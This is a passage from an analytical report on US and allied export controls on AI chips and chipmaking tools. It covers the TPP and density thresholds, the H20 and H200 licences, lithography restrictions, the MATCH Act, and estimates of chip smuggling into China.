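By then the limit on single machines mattered less, because engineers could link ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a problem among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000, and it calls the control ineffective for this reason.

The Defense Department concluded in 2001 that clusters did not match a single high-performance machine. The size of the gap depends largely on the problem. A thousand separate calculations divide easily among a thousand cheap computers, but in a simulation where each part constantly affects its neighbours, the computers spend much of their time waiting for one another. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was also harder to run than to build, because without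 a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

India had already built a supercomputer by linking processors that were not especially powerful individually. In the late 1980s the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore wanted an X-MP/24 from Cray, the leading American supercomputer maker. The US government feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it would sell India only a smaller Cray for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine used 64 transputers, British processors designed to work in parallel.

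The Takshashila Institution classes the denial of supercomputers as a "Fragile Bloc", a category that doesn't quite fit the Indian case. In a Fragile Bloc, the controlling country holds the key technology but the target can turn to suppliers outside the control. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales, including those to non-communist countries. India built its own machine, PARAM, instead of finding another seller. It bought parts that were too weak for anyone to withhold and supplied the design and software itself. The project gave India a useful machine and experienced engineers, but India still depended on foreign processors.

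MTOPS also measured the wrong kind of work. Cheap processors had gained circuits for sound and video that performed many operations on short numbers, and these inflated a computer's score up to twofold, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new formula counted only operations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need for precision. It multiplied the speed of vector machines, specialised supercomputers that were hard to obtain elsewhere, by 0.9 and that of other machines by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine performing one trillion operations per second scored 0.9 and needed a licence, while an ordinary cluster twice as fast scored 0.6 and did not. Officials accepted this partly because Chinese clusters had already reached similar speeds.

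AI models work well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a rule aimed at AI has to count operations on these numbers, which the 2006 formula left out.

### How the rules measure an AI chip

The rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its total processing performance, or TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Del Sozzo et al. give the formula as

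TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation).

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Chip makers usually advertise a speed that already includes this doubling, so TPP is that speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia lists the A100, its leading AI chip from 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. Nvidia's data sheets often print a speed twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but that figure doesn't count under the rule.

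The table applies this arithmetic to Nvidia's specifications. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
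| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by taking the A100 and H100 and cutting the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. Both kept their full TPP (the H800 also lost most of its 64-bit speed, which matters little for AI). The slower links did less harm than one might expect from the size of the cut, because they affect only the time chips spend exchanging results. If a cluster of H100s spends ten seconds of each training step calculating and one second exchanging results, the exchange takes 2.25 seconds on H800s, which makes the whole step about 11 per cent longer. Programmers can avoid some of that delay by exchanging one set of results while the chips calculate the next. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s.

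In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under control. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Nvidia then produced a version of the RTX 4090 for China that was about a tenth slower.

BIS also began to use performance density. Under a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could sell small, efficient chips that each fell below 4,800 and let the buyer join them together. The new rule extended the strictest controls to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

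A manufacturer could reduce a chip's density by making it larger, but lithography machines cannot print a single chip much larger than about 858 square millimetres. At that size a TPP of 2,400 gives a density of 2.8, well above 1.6, so in practice no single piece of silicon could reach 2,400 without coming under control. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, which was 15 per cent of the H100's. It used the same 814-square-millimetre silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capacity switched off, so its density was also low enough to avoid control.

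The H20 had the full link speed of the H100 because the rule no longer counted link speed. A buyer could match the arithmetic performance of one H100 by combining about seven H20s, though they would cost more and use more electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the chip controls do not themselves stop buyers from combining weaker chips. The auditors had found the same weakness in the MTOPS limits.

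### The H20 and the control on memory

The H20 was poor value for training but very good at running trained models. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory but does only about two operations with each weight. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, an H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H100 does the arithmetic much faster but needs almost 21 milliseconds to read the weights, so the H20 is quicker for a single user.

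Companies usually serve many users at once, reading the model's weights once to generate everyone's next token. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users, when the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck. The H20's advantage therefore depends on how a company runs its service, but the chip was far closer to the H100 at this work than its TPP of 2,368 implies. Del Sozzo et al. find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Memory increasingly limits a chip's performance, and a limit on arithmetic speed does not account for this.

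The H20 gets its bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only three companies make the advanced versions in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 BIS began controlling HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack. According to Del Sozzo et al., exporters can generally still sell memory built to the older HBM2 standard, but not to newer ones.

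This control was aimed at Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which could design a processor but needed foreign memory. China's memory makers were already producing HBM2 and planned to ship the next main version, HBM3, in 2026, so the control will probably leave Chinese processors with slower or scarcer memory only for a time. The control covers memory sold separately, while BIS judges memory already packaged with a processor by the processor's performance. The H20 therefore remained legal to sell to China until April 2025, when Washington barred it for about three months.

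### What happened to the H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25 per cent cut, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. It was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but its TPP was almost seven times that of the H20.

The rule that followed in January 2026 allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl, a data-centre company, calculates a TPP of 20,800 for the MI325X, a rival chip from the American company AMD, in its post *BIS Reverses Course*. BIS named both chips as examples and appears to have set the limits to fit existing products.

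BIS also tried to stop companies from designing a new chip to fit the limits by accepting only chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The exporter has to certify that its total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The buyer has to screen remote users, and the applicant must list those based in China, Russia and several other countries. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States for testing. The government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

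The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But the Chinese government was reluctant to let the chips in. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, after China began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

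Those chips went to Hong Kong. The American rule offered easier review only for buyers in Macau and China, which includes Hong Kong for export purposes, so few other places could have satisfied both governments. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

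On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October but was no longer shipping any. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, far fewer than the estimated stockpile of 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales or the estimate is too high. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Beijing's restrictions are one likely cause, but American politics may have contributed. On the same day Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

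### Whether to sell chips one step behind the best

Supporters of the H200 sales argue that China will remain dependent on American chips if it buys them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a prediction by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Chinese engineers keep using CUDA, Huawei will find it harder to win them over.

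The market outside China partly supports this argument. By 2025 AMD's best chip was 12 per cent faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic, but Del Sozzo et al. conclude that this was not enough to threaten Nvidia's position, largely because of CUDA. In *H200*, the technology policy analyst James Lewis cites encryption controls as a precedent. He says American software companies were losing ground to foreign ones while Washington restricted encryption, and recovered after it lifted the restrictions in 1999. He also says that the MTOPS limits encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry.

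However, Chinese companies cannot choose the chips they like best, as buyers of encryption software could choose their products. They wanted H200s badly enough to obtain licences from two governments, but Beijing still held most of the chips back because it wants to rely less on American technology. CUDA can keep engineers using Nvidia's chips, but it has little influence on a government willing to accept worse chips for a few years. Beijing might have been more relaxed if Washington had never cut off supplies. After 2022 it had good reason to expect that Washington might do so again, and a few licences were unlikely to change its mind.

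Opponents of the sales mainly worry about how much compute they would add. Del Sozzo et al. calculate that allowing sales of the H200 cut the gap in TPP between the best chip available in the United States and the best one Nvidia could export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, and halved the gap in TPP per dollar from 5.16 times to 2.57. These figures leave out memory, so they exaggerate China's disadvantage with the H20. They also leave out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Del Sozzo et al. rate only slightly below the H200.

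Since the two chips are so close in quality, their number matters more. Del Sozzo et al. cite estimates that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent by 2027. If H200s sustain 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a company with 10,000 of them would need almost ten months for a training run of 10^26 operations. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could do it in about five days, if a company could power and link them all.

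The two sides also disagree, mostly without saying so, about whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one. Chinese demand for AI computing is growing, and Huawei can make only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes, so it can probably sell everything it produces. For now, most imported H200s would add to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. The case for selling becomes stronger if Chinese factories catch up with demand, because each H200 might then take a customer from Huawei, along with some of the money it needs to improve. Whether they catch up depends largely on the chipmaking machines they can buy.

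## Controlling the tools that make chips

A Chinese company would gain more by smuggling in a lithography machine than an AI chip, because the machine could print chips for a decade or more, but it is far harder to smuggle. In the 1820s, an exporter could send a spinning machine across the Channel as a crate of parts for a good mechanic to assemble. The lithography machines that only ASML sells are about the size of a bus, cost roughly $200 million to $400 million each and travel in dozens of containers. ASML's engineers assemble them at the customer's factory and keep returning to service them, and the company has sold so few that it knows where they are.

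The drawback of controlling tools is that it works slowly, because the target keeps every machine it has already bought. The effect builds only as those machines wear out and manufacturers elsewhere move on to better ones.

### Printing a chip with light

A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine projects an image onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the image into the material underneath. The narrowest line that the machine can print in one exposure is roughly

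line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k falls as engineers get more out of the process, but it cannot go below 0.25, and 0.3 is good in practice.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. These immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, so at the same k they print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

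Factories can get finer lines from DUV by patterning the same layer more than once. One method prints and etches half the lines, then prints the rest in the gaps, which works only if the second exposure lines up with the first to within a few nanometres. Another coats both sides of each printed line with a thin film and removes the line itself, leaving two narrower ones. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips, a trade name rather than a measurement, with DUV alone in 2018. In 2023 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, made 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone the same way.

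EUV light is hard to make and handle. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. In the late 1990s a group of American chipmakers led by Intel paid US national laboratories to develop the technology, and let ASML join but not its Japanese rivals. Nikon worked on EUV separately and eventually gave up. ASML spent about 17 years and €6 billion on it, and in 2013 bought Cymer, the Californian company that makes the light source. A new competitor would have to repeat much of this work and find suppliers that could do the same.

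### What the extra steps cost

Every extra patterning step is another chance to ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, the yield, meaning the share of chips that work, is approximately

yield = e^(−A × n × d)

where A is the chip's area, n the number of critical patterning steps and d the average number of fatal defects that each step adds per square centimetre.

As an invented example, suppose each critical step adds 0.005 defects per square centimetre, and a design needs 15 such steps with EUV or 40 with DUV. For a large AI chip of 6 square centimetres, 64 per cent of the chips made with EUV would work, compared with 30 per cent of those made with DUV. A wafer with room for about 90 such chips would produce 57 good ones with EUV and 27 with DUV. Engineers reduce defects with practice, but at any given defect rate, a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. At the DUV defect rate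 in this example, 82 per cent of phone processors of 1 square centimetre would still work. A successful Huawei phone is therefore weak evidence that SMIC can make AI chips cheaply.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many chips one machine can help make. A DUV machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year makes 1.2 million exposures. At 40 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 30,000 wafers, or 810,000 working AI chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, which the machine could match in fifteen months. The Chinese chips would be weaker, and the factory would also need hundreds of other machines, but the comparison explains why supporters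 of tool controls worry so much about each sale.

### Using a chokepoint and wearing it out

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already have. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both depend on domestic law and institutions, so a country that hosts a hub may still be unable to exploit it.

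Lithography does not fit this account neatly, because the hub is in the Netherlands but the US government most wants to use it. US leverage comes from American parts and technology, above all the light source that Cymer makes in California.

The usual reply is that chokepoints erode once a government uses them, because customers look for other suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that further limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Dassen has sales to protect, but Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research that associates the controls with more domestic substitution in China.

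Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry in 2014, but the controls made Chinese chipmakers more willing to use Chinese tools. While SMIC could order from ASML, it had little reason to risk a production line on an untested Chinese machine. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes a similar point about Chinese lithography, which for years had suppliers and ambitions but nobody with the money and influence to make a factory commit to an unproven tool, a role Huawei now fills.

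How much this matters depends on how quickly the chokepoint erodes. If a substitute takes twenty years to develop, a government can use the chokepoint for most of that time, and eventually losing it may be acceptable.

### How the rules cover Dutch and Japanese machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse for a machine that SMIC had ordered. Older tools were harder to control, because the American rules of October 2022 bound US toolmakers but left ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, free to keep selling much of what they made to China.

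The United States negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments and reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's rules, which cover 23 types of equipment and do not name China, took effect that July. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American ones, and some existing licences let ASML ship until the end of the year. They covered ASML's newer immersion machines but left out two older models that factories could also use, with enough effort, to make 7-nanometre chips. The United States restricted those models for advanced Chinese factories in late 2023, and the Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024.

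BIS could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule instead of waiting. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain American technology, but it exempted tools from the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption avoided a dispute with the two allies whose tools mattered most. Washington had claimed the legal power to stop their sales but did not use it.

Chinese companies used the delay to buy more chipmaking tools. Their purchases from the five largest toolmakers reached $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to a congressional investigation covered in ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The sales were legal. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that China provided 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 per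 cent of ASML's. The investigation's report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that more than half of the immersion machines ASML sold that year went to China.

Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML was filling old Chinese orders that it had been too busy to meet, and many of the machines went to factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. But The Standard's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military linked companies* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold much more to restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. One would expect this from uneven rules, and it cost the American companies sales without denying China much. Washington was not always strict with its own companies either. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 but kept licensing tool exports to it, as the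 House Select Committee on the CCP points out.

### Closing the foreign foundries

Chinese chip designers can avoid the shortage of tools at home by ordering from a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. In 2024 investigators found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. Huawei had obtained the silicon through another Chinese customer of TSMC, without TSMC's knowledge.

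BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to treat any processor made on a 16-nanometre or finer process as a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do this if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The rule puts the burden of proof on TSMC, which knows far more about its customers' designs than a licensing officer could.

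The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer has no approved or authorised status. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, and the new limits apply to packaging companies as well as foundries. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. A Chinese designer that can no longer persuade a foreign foundry to take an order has to go to SMIC.

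### What Chinese firms could make by late 2026

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's flagship phone, on its most advanced process, N+3. A teardown showed SMIC was packing transistors more densely than before. But in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) still groups the process with 7-nanometre technology and finds it well behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency. On this measure, SMIC is roughly eight years behind TSMC.

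SMIC does not publish its yields. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei's yield on Ascend chips had risen to almost 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. That figure applied to an older process than N+3, and the yield has probably improved since.

SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 90.8 per cent of it came from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). The article, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes observers who call the move to domestic chips irreversible. But SMIC attributed the growth to power-management, controller and speciality memory chips, which do not need its most advanced process, so the record is weak evidence about AI processors.

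In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Their total arithmetic speed would be about four-fifths that of the 600,000 H200s that Nvidia's customers had in storage in Hong Kong in November. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised a new chip every year until 2029. This road map shows when the designs should be ready but doesn't show how many chips SMIC can make. According to estimates that Del Sozzo et al. cite, Huawei's capacity will keep shrinking relative to Nvidia's until 2027.

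China's memory makers are closer to the leaders. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, began mass production on its fifth-generation technology in September 2026, starting with products for phones and laptops. To make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, CXMT must also stack memory chips and connect them vertically, which is difficult to do without ruining many of them.

In lithography, China has moved from prototypes to small-scale production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes Chinese immersion machines approaching limited commercial use in July. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives the target as five machines a year, against about 130 from ASML. If ASML sold more than 65 immersion machines to China in 2024, Chinese makers would need more than thirteen years at five a year to replace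 that one year of imports.

SMIC and Huawei are both testing the best-known of these machines, from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. Stanciuc, citing the Financial Times, reports that the machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Chinese engineers have apparently learned to build much of the machine but not its hardest part. Governments could respond by controlling lenses and light sources as strictly as finished machines.

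A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light, and that the government hoped to make chips with it by 2028. The prototype had made no chips by August 2026. A Chinese start-up has separately shown a 15-watt light source built with 90 per cent domestic parts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes it as years from being usable. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers would use its machines in volume. The engineers who left ASML took valuable tacit knowledge with them, but most of the people at Zeiss who make ASML's mirrors stayed there.

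### The MATCH Act

Congress has been trying to close the gap between American and allied rules by setting a deadline. In April 2026, the Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). It tells officials to persuade allied governments to adopt equivalent controls and, if they fail, to impose American controls on the allies' machines. In June, Baumgartner offered a milder version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

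| Provision | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the key tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |

Both versions would restrict servicing as well as sales, and both would expire after five years. Suppliers would need a licence to sell key tools anywhere in China, not just to named companies, so a named company could no longer avoid the requirement by ordering through an unlisted subsidiary. The amendment exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China and suggests that officials consider components such as lasers, optics and DUV light sources. It would also let officials remove the exemptions that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers now have. An earlier change dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic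 etching tools, which carve deep holes at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

The deadlines give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, which is the problem the bill is supposed to solve. With the extension, the June version gives allies up to 300 days, almost as long as the gap between the American and Dutch rules in 2022 and 2023. Officials who want the extension must certify that it is worth the risk and describe what they have done to prevent stockpiling. But Chinese buyers could start ordering as soon as the bill passed, and ASML would have good reason to deliver early.

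The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington in the second week of December to argue against it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The same article puts China's share of ASML's revenue at about a fifth, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The dispute resembles the one over the pipeline in 1982, except that this time the allies accept the purpose of the controls and object mainly to Washington deciding for them.

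A senator had suggested that the measure might slip into 2027, but on 8 December the House published a defence bill that included it, and a vote was possible that week. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that toolmakers can now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

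### Which shortage limits China most

Analysts disagree about what holds back Chinese AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that high-bandwidth memory was the bottleneck, because Huawei was relying on a stockpile of foreign memory. Both can be right at different times, because SMIC's production can be the limit until Huawei's stockpile runs out and memory becomes the constraint.

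The evidence from 2026 suggests that SMIC's capacity is the tighter limit, but probably not mainly because it lacks lithography machines. Each Ascend 910C contains two pieces of silicon, so 600,000 of them need 1.2 million. With the invented figures used earlier, two DUV machines could print that many. Even if the true number is 20, ASML sold China several times as many in 2024 alone. SMIC has to split its best production lines between AI chips and phone chips, and it loses a large share of what it makes to defects. Doubling its yield on AI chips would double their output without another machine.

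New restrictions on DUV sales would therefore do little to Chinese AI chip production for the next year or two. A ban on servicing could matter sooner. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says a servicing ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, because they need constant attention from the engineers who build them. That may overstate the effect, since Chinese technicians have worked beside ASML's for years and their employers have had plenty of warning to stockpile spare parts. But worn optics and drifting alignment would lower SMIC's yields first on the chips that need the most exposures, including AI processors. In the longer term, the lack of EUV matters most, because each finer generation of chips needs even more DUV steps, while EUV lets TSMC make its customers' chips in fewer.

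## Smuggling, resale and rented access

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy enough chips from Nvidia or Huawei can buy smuggled ones or rent computing power from a data centre abroad. Until November 2026, American rules forbade smuggling but mostly allowed renting. A company that can rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia has less reason to pay a smuggler for them.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for P and can resell it in China for Q. The authorities seize it on the way with probability p, in which case the smuggler loses the server and pays an extra penalty F. On average, the trade pays if

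(1 − p)Q − P − pF > 0.

If a smuggler buys a server for 100 and can resell it for 150, smuggling stops being profitable when the authorities seize one server in three. With a penalty of 100 for each seized server, it stops being profitable at one in five. In general, the break-even chance of seizure is (Q − P) ÷ (Q + F), where P is the purchase price, Q is the resale price and F is the penalty.

Real margins seem to be at least this large. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts resale prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, so the seller could have expected a profit unless the chance of seizure was above a half. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates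 that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. A $200 million penalty would lower the break-even chance of seizure in that deal to about 17 per cent.

Penalties deter only people whom American or allied courts can reach. Selling controlled chips is not illegal in China, so the final sellers risk little and can advertise openly. The people who divert the chips in other countries bear most of the legal risk.

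Tighter enforcement also raises the price of smuggled goods. If smugglers compete until they only just break even, they charge (P + pF) ÷ (1 − p), where P is what the goods cost them, p is the chance of seizure and F is the penalty if they are caught. With no penalty, raising the chance of seizure from a fifth to a third raises the price of goods that cost 100 from 125 to 150, and the trade continues if buyers will pay. British machine smugglers reportedly charged an average of 25 per cent, which implies that they expected to lose at most one shipment in five. Chinese developers have been willing to pay a lot. CNAS counts 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the training hardware is public, and only two used Chinese chips.

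### Resellers, front companies and landlords

Some smuggled chips pass through ordinary resellers in countries where American companies can sell freely. A distributor buys a few servers and resells them to another distributor, and the last buyer in the chain is in China. Nvidia and the server maker may know only the first customer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that the diversion happened at the level of "our customers' customers' customer".

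For larger orders, smugglers need a buyer that looks capable of using the equipment. CNAS distinguishes shell companies, which buy fairly small quantities from resellers and re-export them, from real cloud companies set up as fronts, which buy in bulk from manufacturers and send on part of what they receive. These fronts are harder to expose because they have a real data centre and perhaps real customers. Inspectors can see that such a company owns thousands of chips but cannot tell how many are missing.

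In testimony to a House committee in 2025, the technology policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when BIS tightened its rules. By the middle of 2024, journalists had interviewed people in eight separate networks, each of which had completed deals worth more than $100 million. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China during three months of 2025, when Washington had barred Nvidia's H20. "It's like a seafood market," one distributor told the newspaper. "There's no shortage." The Soviet Union used its intelligence services to obtain restricted technology, but most of the known chip smuggling looks commercial.

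Customers can rent chips without moving them. They can usually send their data over a network, but in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report.

### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

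Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch converts other chips to H100s by their computing power in 8-bit arithmetic, so a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as more than two H100s.

The first of Epoch AI's two methods starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on the detection rate. If half the alleged chips reached China, that is 141,000 chips. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this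 method. If they detect a tenth, the total is 1.4 million, and if they detect four-fifths, it is 176,000.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central figure of about 25 per cent draws on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which seem better comparisons than drug smuggling but are still weak evidence about servers. The starting figure is also uncertain, because two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of it, and no court has ruled on either.

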